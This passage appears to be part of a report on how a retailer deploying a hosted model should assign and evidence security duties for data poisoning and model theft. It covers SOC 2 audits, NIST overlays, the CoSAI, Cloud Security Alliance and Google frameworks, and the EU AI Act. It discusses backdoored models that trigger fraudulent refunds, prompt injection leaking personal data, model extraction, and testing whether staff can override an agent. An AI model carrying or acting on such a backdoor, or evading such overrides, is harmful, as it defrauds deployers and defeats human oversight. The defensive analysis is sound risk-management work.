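Private companies more often rely on SOC 2 reports, which independent accounting firms write. The service company describes the system that the auditor will examine. The audit must cover security. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and *processing integrity* (whether the system processes data completely and accurately).

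In a Type I report, an auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures, called exceptions. The auditor can give a clean opinion despite some exceptions, so a customer should read the test results as well as the opinion.

Most service companies use subcontractors, and the report can treat them in two ways. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also tests the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the *carve-out method*, the report leaves those controls out and states what the company assumes the subcontractor does. Carving out is often practical, because a large cloud company has its own SOC 2 report and won't admit a separate auditor for every customer. However, the deployer then has to read the subcontractor's report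 as well.

The report also lists *complementary user entity controls*, which the service company assumes its customers run. These might include protecting API keys, removing former employees' accounts and reviewing who has administrator access. If the retailer doesn't do these things, the auditor's conclusions may not hold for the retailer's use of the service.

### A clean report that says nothing about poisoning

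Suppose the developer of the retailer's model also hosts it and sends the retailer a clean SOC 2 Type II report for July 2025 to June 2026. The report covers the service that receives customers' requests and the website where customers manage their accounts. It carves out the cloud company that owns the servers. The system description does not include the separate machines on which the developer trains its models.

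| Risk in the retailer's register | Evidence from the report |
|---|---|
| An intruder enters the developer's customer-facing service | Direct evidence for the twelve months tested |
| The same intrusion in October 2026 | Indirect evidence, because the tested period ended in June |
| A break-in at the cloud company | None about that company's own controls |
| Theft of the retailer's API key from the retailer | None, because the report assumes the retailer protects it |
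| Poisoned training data | None, because training is outside the audited system |

The retailer could ask the developer to include training in the next audit. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors to obtain reports such as SOC 2 and confirm that the reports cover training environments and data pipelines. The auditor could then test who can change a dataset and whether someone approved each change. The results would be useful evidence of whether an employee or intruder had tampered with the data.

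The wider audit would still reveal little about poisoned web pages, because they reach the dataset through the developer's normal crawl even when every access control works as designed. The retailer should therefore record tampering inside the developer's systems separately from poisoned data collected from the web, since the audit would support only the entry on tampering.

A FedRAMP authorisation also needs careful reading, because it may not cover the systems used to train a model. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform had received authorisation at the Moderate level. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* requires providers to include resources that are likely to handle federal customers' data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A training system that never receives agency data doesn't handle it, but might affect its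 integrity, since a backdoored model could corrupt an agency's records. The rule does not mention training. Agencies can check whether OpenAI's training systems were included, because OpenAI lets them review the assessed scope.

In its criteria for giving AI services priority, FedRAMP (2025) asked for features such as single sign-on, access roles and separation of customers' data. None of the criteria concerned the integrity of the data used to train the original model.

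### Testing a control and testing its result

To check access to a provider's servers, an auditor typically gets a list of accounts from the servers, picks a sample and asks for the approval behind each one. The auditor also compares the accounts with the staff list to see whether former employees still have access. Another competent auditor would probably reach the same conclusion.

NIST considers a control effective if the organisation has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended and it produces the desired outcome. For a control on server access, evidence of the first two is also strong evidence of the third. If only approved accounts exist and the server rejects everyone else, the control keeps out most unauthorised people, although an attacker with a stolen password may still get in.

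The auditor can confirm that the developer installed a filter for poisoned training data and ran it on every file. The auditor can't judge the outcome, because nobody knows how many poisoned documents got through. Testing the finished model doesn't solve this problem, because no accepted audit can show that a model has no backdoor.

In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to ensure that providers carry out adversarial testing, including for poisoning, and deal with the findings. It sets no minimum detection rate for this testing, so a provider could pass with a weak test that found nothing. A deployer should therefore ask for the test method and its known miss rate along with the result.

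### SAFE-AI's map from threats to controls

In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) tried to fit AI threats into this existing system. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They divided an AI system into its environment, software platform, models and data, and listed the SP 800-53 controls relevant to each threat in each part. They identified 100 controls that AI may affect, and wrote questions for assessors to ask about them.

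The paper concludes that controls on AI services are typically hybrid, whether the service is in-house or in the cloud, so the organisation using the service must work out exactly which parts it inherits and which it must run itself. The paper also describes the residual risk for each threat. The table counts each control once per threat, even if the control applies to several parts of the system.

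| Threat | Controls listed | Part of the residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure or theft of a model | 15 | Public documents and routine use can reveal information about it |
| Compromised or unvetted outside models | 9 | A trusted supplier may be compromised without knowing it |
| Data poisoning | 6 | The data used as a baseline for checks may be incomplete or unrepresentative |
| Model poisoning, such as altered weights or code | 1 | Attacks may go undetected despite vigilant monitoring and testing |

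The number of controls doesn't measure protection, since one good control can protect better than ten weak ones. But the pattern makes sense because a model is a file, and security teams have long experience protecting files from theft but much less detecting what a model has learned from bad data.

The entries for poisoning are also easy to misuse. The six controls against data poisoning include SC-8, which protects data in transit, and SI-10, which checks inputs. SC-8 would stop someone from altering a document as it moved between servers, but it would not stop the crawler from collecting a document that was already poisoned. The retailer could encrypt its traffic to the host, check its customers' messages and mark both controls as implemented, even though neither step would affect the developer's training data.

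SR-8, which covers notices from suppliers, is an even clearer example. Kressel and colleagues list it among the controls for compromised outside models, while Esri tells customers in its matrix to meet it by subscribing to a news feed. A deployer could likewise record SR-8 as met by subscribing to a model provider's feed. The feed might help the deployer react to a compromise that the provider had discovered and announced, but it would not prevent or detect one.

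The descriptions of residual risk give no probabilities, but they are probably more useful to a deployer than the lists of codes. Kressel and colleagues also list ignoring residual risk as an option for organisations, but NIST's guidance on risk registers rules this out.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is writing its own *overlays* to adapt SP 800-53 for AI. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for a particular technology or use. In January, NIST (2026) outlined five volumes: an overview and overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It planned to publish the first drafts by the quarter that ended in June and to finish the series in 2027.

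NIST's project to write SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems is running late. Its web page took its new name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The newest overlay document listed there is still the January outline. It covers predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, so a retailer with a language-model assistant has no finished overlay to follow. Using the overlays will be optional once they are published.

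The planned split between users and developers should help deployers because it could keep a developer's duties out of a customer's checklist. The outline covers models hosted by third parties, but it doesn't divide the tasks between vendor and customer for any of the 11 controls it works through. For SA-11(2), which concerns threat modelling by developers, it assumes the methods are consistent whether the organisation builds the model or buys it from a vendor. A customer can ask for consistent methods in a contract but cannot implement them at the vendor.

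Control SA-15(1) has the same difficulty. The outline suggests quality metrics that include acceptable levels of trust in the training data, and calls for organisations not to deploy models that miss their targets. The retailer cannot measure how trustworthy a hosted model's training data is. It could require evidence from the developer and reject the model if none arrives, but marking a cell "meets metric" would be false coverage if the developer had only promised good data.

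Other parts of the outline suit deployers better. For AC-6, it recommends giving people, services and AI agents only the access they need. The retailer can apply this to its refund assistant without knowing anything about the model's training.

NIST also published a draft on AI data centres in 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* reports that the draft treats security as shared among operators, their tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on the operators' duties. The draft covers the computing environment, so it is more relevant to break-ins at a host than to poisoned data.

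### Whether to reuse the old system

Deployers have strong practical reasons to reuse existing security controls for AI systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that AI systems depend on ordinary IT infrastructure, and that many organisations already have processes for running and assessing SP 800-53 controls. The attackers at Fireworks used stolen credentials and a compromised cloud supplier, which are familiar problems in cloud security. A company that replaced its existing controls with a new AI checklist might miss this more likely kind of attack.

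An audit report also gives the retailer details it can check, unlike a provider's statement that it "takes security seriously". The report has an author, a scope and dates, so the retailer can find out that testing ended in June or that the audit excluded the cloud company's controls.

The main objection to this system is that it mostly records whether controls exist and operate, which may reveal little about an AI-specific threat. A long list of correct codes can make an entry on poisoning look well supported when leaving it blank would be more accurate. Timing is also a weakness, because a SOC 2 report assesses a company's procedures over several months and does not certify any particular model version, while a host may change its models several times in that period.

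This objection is much stronger for poisoning than for theft or break-ins, so a deployer can reuse the system selectively. NIST's definition of inheritance suggests that the deployer should claim an inherited control only if someone has assessed it, and only against the threat the assessment tested. The retailer could cite the SOC 2 report for intrusions into the developer's customer-facing service. It would write "no assessed control" in its poisoning entry until it had relevant evidence from the developer.

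The retailer's compensating control, the refund cap, fits well into the existing system for recording cloud security controls. The retailer can record it under AC-6 because it restricts what the assistant may do. An auditor can test the cap whether or not the model has a backdoor. The auditor can submit a refund of $101 against the $100 limit and check that the software rejects it, then try to exceed the daily limit with many smaller refunds.

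## Responsibility matrices written for AI

Auditors and governments designed SOC 2 reports and the SP 800-53 catalogue for ordinary computer systems, so a deployer has to decide where poisoned training data or stolen weights belong in them. Several organisations now publish schemes for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) divides an AI system into components and assigns each one to a party. The Cloud Security Alliance starts from a list of controls, and Google from a list of risks. A risk register needs an entry for each risk, so a deployer cannot copy a table of components or controls directly into it.

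### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI published version 1.0 of its framework in May 2026. It divides an AI system into five layers and gives each component exactly one accountable party, which must answer for the result even if others do some of the work. According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), the contributors included Meta and Anthropic, which develop models. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the framework assigns accountability, but it makes model providers accountable for training data and model safety.

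The customer's duties depend on how it obtains the model. The table shows the customer's cells in CoSAI's overview, where "customer" means the organisation that buys the service, such as the retailer.

| Layer, with an example from the refund assistant | Finished product | Hosted model | Platform for building agents | Own model on rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage (refund policy) | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
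| Information (order histories) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application (refund tool) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform (servers that run the model) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider (the trained model) | N/A | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

"Shared" appears in 11 of the 20 cells. CoSAI defines it as two parties with complementary duties, so the customer has to split each shared layer into smaller tasks to follow the rule of one accountable party. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) does this for companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. Chuvala is a security consultant, and neither CoSAI nor Anthropic has endorsed the mapping. It separates keeping the application online from keeping the model available, because different companies may run the application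 and the model. Anthropic is accountable for the model in every arrangement, but the platform may be Anthropic's, AWS's or Google's, depending on where the customer buys access.

The provider's cells in the overview are less helpful because all 20 read "Provider-managed", even where the customer runs its own model and has full accountability. In a more detailed table for that arrangement, CoSAI writes that the provider's part in the model layer depends on the model's source. The retailer should therefore work from the detailed tables.

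### One prompt injection, four accountable parties

CoSAI's main example is the prompt injection from the first section, in which a chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the platform provider accountable, along with the model provider, the application developer and the deploying organisation. The platform provider must keep its customers' processes apart, which limits how far the damage can spread. CoSAI expects the model provider to document known weaknesses, and the deploying organisation to classify its data and have an incident plan.

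The deploying organisation and the developer are each responsible for a different fix. The deploying organisation can cut the chatbot's database access the same day, without waiting for the developer to make the model more resistant to attack.

The retailer can apply the same method to a poisoned model, a case CoSAI does not work through. If a backdoor made the refund assistant pay a fraudster, the developer would answer for the training data, the application builder for a refund tool without limits, and the retailer for setting the limits too high. The host's responsibility is harder to settle because CoSAI expects whoever runs a model to stop compromised models from executing, but a model backdoored before release would match the developer's published hash and pass the host's check.

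A second table in the framework assigns accountability for each kind of text that goes into a prompt. With a hosted model, the customer is accountable for users' messages and the standing instructions, and the model provider is accountable for built-in safety instructions. Retrieved documents are marked "Shared". For the refund assistant, the retailer should take full accountability for retrieved documents, because only its own staff can correct a poisoned returns policy.

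### The evidence CoSAI asks for

CoSAI's minimum evidence from a model provider has five items:

- *model cards*, which describe a model's uses, test results and limits
- documents about the training data
- bias evaluations
- results from *red teams*, testers who attack the model on purpose
- a list of the software components used.

For the model layer it also mentions signed records of how the provider built its software. A companion workbook gives more detailed requirements.

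Two of these items could help with poisoning. The training-data documents may show whether the developer used a dataset that later proved to be poisoned. Red-team results are relevant if the testers searched for triggers and the report gives their miss rate. The list of software components would not reveal a poisoned web page, because it covers programs, not training text.

The minimum list for model providers includes nothing specific to weight theft. CoSAI instead asks the platform provider for a SOC 2 report and a summary of penetration tests. If one company trains the model and another hosts it, the retailer could collect every item on both lists and still have no evidence about the security of the developer's own copy of the weights. The retailer would have to ask the developer separately which attackers its protections are meant to stop.

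Chuvala suggests asking Anthropic for the model card of the exact version in use, its safety policy, a SOC 2 Type II report, recent red-team summaries and its policy on announcing changes in model behaviour. The last item is a useful addition, because a change can make the retailer's earlier tests out of date, but the list omits the training-data documents that CoSAI requires. Chuvala and CoSAI also define T5 differently. In CoSAI's example scale for human intervention, T5 is the top tier and means an emergency shutdown, while Chuvala uses it for an "audit-only override", in which people review the agent's actions afterwards. A retailer that copied the label from one document and the meaning from the other could record an emergency stop that does not exist.

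CoSAI's evidence requirements are more exact for the parts that a deployer can test. It grades agents by how independently they act, from L0, which only provides information, to L5, which is fully autonomous. A refund assistant that pays small claims within fixed limits under active supervision would be at L3. At that level, CoSAI requires evidence that the limits work and a documented quarterly test of whether people can override the agent. The override tests would also help against a backdoor, since they show whether staff can stop the assistant whatever the cause of its behaviour.

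### Where an inherited risk can disappear

As described in the first section, copying CoSAI's "N/A" for finished products into a risk register can hide an inherited risk. CoSAI makes this mistake more likely by defining the label to mean that the layer does not apply in that arrangement, even though the provider's cell for the same layer includes training-data governance and model safety. CoSAI's definition of "provider-managed" has a better phrase, "customer inherits controls". The retailer could write "inherited" in its own copy of the matrix, with the number of the matching risk register entry.

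The same problem can arise with a hosted model. The matrix for the platform layer lists the deploying organisation as "Not Involved" in model safety and security systems. The organisation doesn't operate those systems, but it would bear losses if they failed.

Fine-tuning creates the opposite problem, because the framework can assign a deployer's own risk to the provider. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, while the application developer does the work and the deploying organisation supports it. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on its old customer conversations, the provider would be accountable for data that the retailer chose. Elsewhere, CoSAI makes users of hosted models responsible for fine-tuning decisions and for managing training data. The retailer should follow that assignment and keep the risk.

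A larger gap concerns data poisoning and model theft themselves. CoSAI assigns related work, such as checking data sources and securing the training infrastructure, but it names the two threats only in an example prompt for an AI assistant. The user gives the assistant the framework and asks it to map five risks. For each risk, the assistant should identify:

- the main risk owner
- any shared owners
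- who implements the controls
- who verifies them
- who has authority to accept the risk.

These are the right questions for a deployer, and they separate verification from ownership. But CoSAI doesn't provide a completed table, so two companies could use different assistants and get different answers from the same framework. The suggested instructions also include "Never leave accountability ambiguous", which could encourage the assistant to name a verifier for pretraining data even when nobody with access has agreed to check it. The assistant is also instructed to identify gaps, so a good one might point out the problem. A retailer using the prompt should explicitly allow "nobody" as an answer and check every name against a contract or a job description.

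CoSAI would reply to this criticism that the framework only assigns accountability. The framework "complements rather than replaces" other documents, such as NIST's AI risk management framework and the ISO 42001 standard for managing AI. It makes the customer's governance staff responsible for keeping a risk register with owners and deadlines, and leaves the consequences of failure to laws and contracts.

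This is a reasonable defence of many of the framework's omissions, since CoSAI cannot know how much the retailer would lose to fraudulent refunds or how much risk its managers would accept. But the missing table would mostly list owners and verifiers, which are matters of accountability. CoSAI could also have supplied default answers for pretraining data, because they would be similar for most customers of hosted models.

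CoSAI's template for recording gaps has fields for the layer, current state, severity, responsible party, deadline and dependencies. A deployer would need to add fields for evidence and residual risk before using it as a register.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix comes closer to specifying who should do what about a threat. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, and the Alliance publishes separate guidance for model providers, AI customers and other roles. The Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* describes the earlier version's spreadsheet, which classifies each control by owner and type of threat. Tripwire, a security company, lists data poisoning and model theft among the nine types, so a deployer can look up the controls for either threat.

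The table compares one control on training data with one on protecting the model. It draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and the matching guidance for AI customers.

| Control | Guidance for model providers | Guidance specific to AI customers |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-21, preventing and detecting data poisoning | Vet data sources, trace data to its origin, audit datasets and record who changes them | Report unexpected model behaviour, compare outputs with expected business results and watch for illogical ones |
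| MDS-08, detecting unauthorised changes to a model | Record a hash and version after every change, in a log that nobody can alter | Require the application provider to supply verifiable evidence of integrity controls |

For DSP-21, the model provider's guidance is only a list meant for all roles. One item is to report strange behaviour "promptly to model provider", so the provider would be reporting to itself. The customer's guidance has three tasks of its own, followed by the same list. A retailer using a hosted model cannot audit the developer's datasets, so it can apply the items on auditing datasets only to data it controls, such as fine-tuning examples and stored documents.

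The three customer tasks are realistic, but they can detect poisoning only after the model visibly misbehaves. Suppose the refund assistant normally pays an average of 36 refunds a day. If the number varies at random, it will usually be between about 24 and 48. If a fraudster used a backdoor to get 20 extra refunds in a day, the total would rise to about 56, which should stand out. Five extra refunds a day would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at $100 each they would cost the retailer $15,000 in 30 days. The retailer can record this monitoring as a compensating control, but if it marked DSP-21 "implemented", readers might think that someone had prevented the poisoning.

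Some of the more specific guidance for model providers appears under other controls. Under DSP-23, on data integrity, providers should build checks for outliers and possible poisoning into the training process. Under MDS-02, they should scan a model after training, use scanners that have been tested for accuracy, and log the settings and results. The retailer could ask for the scan log and the scanner's detection rate, which would be much more informative than a statement that the provider follows DSP-21.

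Under MDS-08, the customer must obtain evidence even though it cannot itself compute the hash of a hosted model. The application provider may not hold the model either, in which case it would have to get the evidence from the host or developer. Even a matching hash would not rule out earlier poisoning, and it could not be used to detect theft, because copying a file leaves its hash unchanged.

For theft, the Alliance's guidance on breach notification is more useful to a customer. Under it, model providers should promptly notify customers of stolen models and manipulated model behaviour, and supply forensic evidence of what the attacker affected. The guidance is not binding on its own, so the retailer should put the duty to notify in its contract.

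The Alliance also marks several of the customer's model-security controls "Not Applicable". For MDS-07, on making models resistant to attack, it explains that the customer neither trains the model nor has access to it. This explanation shows that the label refers to a task and not to the risk. The Alliance gives no such explanation for MDS-10, on continuous monitoring of model performance. A customer that read only MDS-10 could conclude that it had nothing to monitor, although the Alliance tells it in DSP-21 to watch the model's outputs.

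The Cloud Security Alliance covers risk acceptance in separate governance controls, under which customers should name owners for AI risks and have a process for accepting those risks. When a company departs from its own policy, it should record the reason, the approval, the compensating controls and an expiry date. These rules apply to any risk, so the retailer still has to decide who may accept the risk of a backdoor in the refund assistant's model.

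### Google's risk map

Google's *Risks* lists who can mitigate each of 15 risks. It distinguishes *model creators*, who train or develop models, from *model consumers*, who use them to build products. It assigns four risks to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. This list therefore answers part of CoSAI's example prompt, which asks the assistant to map categories from Google's framework.

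Google assigns responsibility for data poisoning to creators alone. This fits pretraining, where the retailer has no access to the data. The definition of creators includes organisations that train models for their own use, so the retailer would become a creator if it fine-tuned the model. OWASP advises protecting stored documents in the same way as training data, which suggests a similar duty for a retailer that only connects the model to its returns policy.

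Google's "Data Poisoning" entry lists nothing for consumers to do, but its "Rogue Actions" entry covers harmful actions that result from poisoning and assigns them to consumers. The controls are limits on an agent's permissions, user control over its actions and checks on its output. The retailer's refund cap belongs under "Rogue Actions", so a retailer that looked up only "Data Poisoning" would miss the controls it can apply.

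One of Google's two model theft risks is *model exfiltration*, which means taking the model itself. Both creators and consumers can mitigate it with measures such as access controls. Including consumers makes sense when they store the weights or put the model on users' devices, but a retailer that only sends requests to a hosted model has no weights to protect.

The second risk, *model reverse engineering*, means recreating a model from its inputs and outputs. Google assigns it to consumers alone and lists control of access to the application as the remedy. This works if an attacker copies the model through the retailer's chatbot, because the retailer can limit the number of questions. But an attacker can also bypass the retailer by opening an account with the provider. Then only the provider can limit what its interface reveals, as OpenAI and Google did after the 2024 extraction attack.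 A company that offers its model over a network may count as both creator and consumer under Google's definitions, but a retailer could easily conclude from the entry that the whole task falls to the retailer.

Google leaves assurance and governance controls out of the map because it expects every party to apply them to every risk, so the map doesn't show who should verify a particular control or accept the remaining risk.

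### What each scheme assigns

The table shows how fully each scheme covers the two threats. For the Cloud Security Alliance, the second row concerns tampering, because its integrity control does not address theft. "General duty" means that the scheme assigns the task for AI risks as a whole but does not name anyone for that threat.

| Scheme and threat | Who prevents | Who verifies | Who accepts the residual risk |
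|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI, data poisoning | Model provider, through training-data governance | General duty of the deployer's governance staff | General duty of the deployer to set acceptable risk levels |
| CoSAI, model theft | Model provider for training systems, platform provider for its own servers | General duty of the deployer's governance staff | General duty of the deployer to set acceptable risk levels |
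| Cloud Security Alliance, data poisoning | Model provider for pretraining data, deployer for its own data | Independent assessors hired by the provider, while the deployer watches outputs | General duty of the deployer |
| Cloud Security Alliance, tampering with the model | Blank, because MDS-08 only detects changes | Providers compare hashes, and the deployer asks for evidence | General duty of the deployer |
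| Google, data poisoning | Model creator | Blank | Blank |
| Google, model exfiltration | Model creator and model consumer | Blank | Blank |

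## What European law makes providers tell deployers

The schemes from CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance and Google are voluntary, so model providers can ignore the evidence they list. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds any company that offers AI models or systems in the EU, wherever it is based. It requires developers to document how they train their models, and developers of the most capable models must also protect those models. However, most of the security information goes to regulators, and the rules that would give deployers the most information do not apply until December 2027.

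### Provider, deployer or both

Article 3 uses "provider" for two kinds of business. A *model provider* develops a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, and puts it on the market. A *system provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or starts using it under its own name. Under Article 3(4), a deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

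The retailer hired a software firm to build its refund assistant and runs the assistant under its own name, so it is probably both the system provider and the deployer, although it did not train the model. If it had bought a finished product, the seller would be the system provider, and the retailer would be only a deployer, with fewer rights to information.

A company that only hosts another developer's model, as Fireworks does, is generally not the model provider, so the developer remains responsible for documenting the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model, such as by fine-tuning it, become model providers only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than the retailer would need to fine-tune a model on old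 customer conversations.

The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. The refund assistant is not high-risk. If the retailer built a second tool on the same hosted model to rank job applicants, that tool would be high-risk, and the retailer would be its provider. The retailer would probably also become the provider if its staff began ranking applicants with a finished general-purpose assistant, because Article 25(1) makes a company the provider when it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

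### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) notes that the full list of standards was still unpublished after its deadline.

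The table shows who must receive each kind of information. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Information | Who must receive it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it | Firms that build on the model | August 2025 |
| Summary of the training data | The public | August 2025 |
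| Detailed technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
| Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| Cybersecurity level of a high-risk system | Its deployers | December 2027 |
| What the provider of a high-risk system needs to know about a model it bought | That provider, under a written agreement | December 2027 |

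The last two dates apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for models.

Some high-risk systems will stay outside the rules for longer. For example, a supplier that starts selling an applicant-ranking tool before December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A retailer that buys the tool in 2029 should therefore check when it first went on sale before assuming that the Act entitles the retailer to security information.

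### What model providers owe the firms that build on them

Article 53 requires model providers to give documentation to system providers who intend to build on the model. The documentation must give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them comply with the Act.

Annex XII lists the minimum contents. Most of the 11 items are practical, such as the licence, the release date and the maximum length of inputs. The last is relevant to poisoning because it covers the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to curate it. A developer could probably satisfy this item by writing that it collected public web pages and removed duplicates and low-quality text. The retailer could cite that statement as evidence of where the data came from, but couldn't use it to tell whether the filters would catch planted documents. The annex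 has no item on the security of the weights.

Regulators can get more information. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation must also explain how the developer obtained and selected the data and what it did to detect unsuitable sources. For the most capable models, the documentation must describe any adversarial testing as well. These details would be much better evidence for the retailer's poisoning entry, but the developer has to give them only to the AI Office and national authorities, which must keep them confidential.

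The retailer could argue that a known weakness to backdoors is one of the "limitations" that Article 53 requires the developer to explain. This seems reasonable if the developer has found the fault and it affects the retailer's use. However, the article also protects trade secrets, and a developer cannot disclose a backdoor it has not discovered.

In its template for the public summary of training data, the AI Office asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most text. Like a signed training record, the summary is useful mainly if researchers later find that a listed dataset was poisoned. It would not reveal documents planted across the comment sections of ordinary websites.

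Deployers that buy finished products have no right to the Annex XII documentation, which goes to the company that built the product. If the software firm that built the refund assistant collects the documentation for the retailer, the retailer's contract should require the firm to pass it on.

Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the documentation unless the model is among the most capable, but they must still publish the training summary. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, so publishing the weights is not enough.

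### Why weight security stops at the AI Office

The Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. Article 55 also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

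A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet this requirement. Companies that sign it state which attackers their security should withstand, including outside criminals and insiders, which resembles RAND's approach of defining security by the attacker. Signatories then choose safeguards to match and describe them to the AI Office. If they suffer a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, they must report it to the Office within five days of learning of it. A model is exempt from the security commitments if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one.

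A deployer would find these reports useful, but Article 55 gives it no right to see them. Under the code, companies need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that could weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. A developer could therefore tell the AI Office about an incident like the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos without telling the retailer. The retailer's knowledge of weight security depends mostly on its contract and on what the developer chooses to publish.

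Publishing a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that a trusted third party could verify sensitive information and keep it confidential. This would suit weight security, because the retailer needs the assessor's findings but not the details of each defence.

A provider's signature on the code of practice is also weak evidence in a risk register. The Digital Omnibus notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

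The law helps deployers more when an attacker takes personal data. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a host that processes customers' data for the retailer to tell the retailer about a breach of that data without undue delay. The retailer can therefore expect a notice if someone steals its customers' conversations from the host, but not necessarily if someone steals only the model.

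### What high-risk systems must do about poisoning

Article 15 explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data (*data poisoning*) or pre-trained components used in training (*model poisoning*).

For the applicant-ranking tool, this duty would fall on the retailer as the system provider, although only the model's developer could have prevented poisoning during pretraining. The definition of model poisoning clearly fits a model that the retailer fine-tunes, but it fits less well if the retailer only sends requests to a hosted model, because the retailer trains nothing. A more general rule in the article probably covers that case, since it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities.

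*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security provisions of Articles 15 and 55. One practical difficulty is how to measure cybersecurity. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the benchmark provision does not mention cybersecurity.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act treats a high-risk system as compliant with the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's requirements. This avoids duplicate assessments, but it doesn't show that the system was tested for backdoors, so the retailer should record it under legal compliance and not as evidence in its poisoning entry.

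Companies that buy a finished high-risk system will benefit from Article 13, which requires the instructions for deployers to state the level of cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system and any known circumstances that could reduce it. For example, a provider might write that an outside firm had tested an applicant-ranking tool against prompt injection but that nobody had tested the underlying model for backdoors. But the provider can pass on only what it knows, and it depends on the model's developer for information about how the model was trained.

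### Written agreements between suppliers

Article 25(4) is meant to close this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of parts and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the higher of the two limits applies.

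The duty is hard to apply when several companies stand between the retailer and the developer. The retailer might hire a software firm that rents a model through AWS, which got it from the developer. The retailer has no contract with the developer and may not know which other companies supplied parts. Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the chain, with each company collecting what it needs from its own supplier. This is more practical than asking the retailer to negotiate with all of them. However, Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely covers agreements further up the chain. If AWS had no right to the developer's poisoning tests, for example, it could not pass them on.

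Suppliers may also try to rule out high-risk uses. Under Article 25(2), the original provider of a system doesn't have to help a company that turns it into a high-risk system if the provider has clearly excluded such changes. Article 25(4) has no such exception, but Schnurr argues that it should also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about the use and accepted it. The retailer should therefore read the terms before it builds the applicant-ranking tool. If the developer prohibits hiring uses, the retailer could have all the duties of a system provider without a right to the information it needs to meet them.

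Schnurr's paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple. These companies could benefit from narrower duties for suppliers, but Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. Schnurr also argues for limiting the requests that suppliers must answer. A supplier with thousands of customers has good reason to want this, because broad requests could delay its answers to important ones. The retailer would have a stronger case if it linked each request to a specific duty, such as the Article 15 duty to deal with poisoning.

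Schnurr suggests that suppliers might share information such as known vulnerabilities, security safeguards, data-quality checks and patches. The paper distinguishes what the supplier sends on its own initiative from what the customer requests. Both belong in the agreement, but automatic notices matter more for poisoning and theft, because the retailer won't know to ask about an incident it has never heard of.

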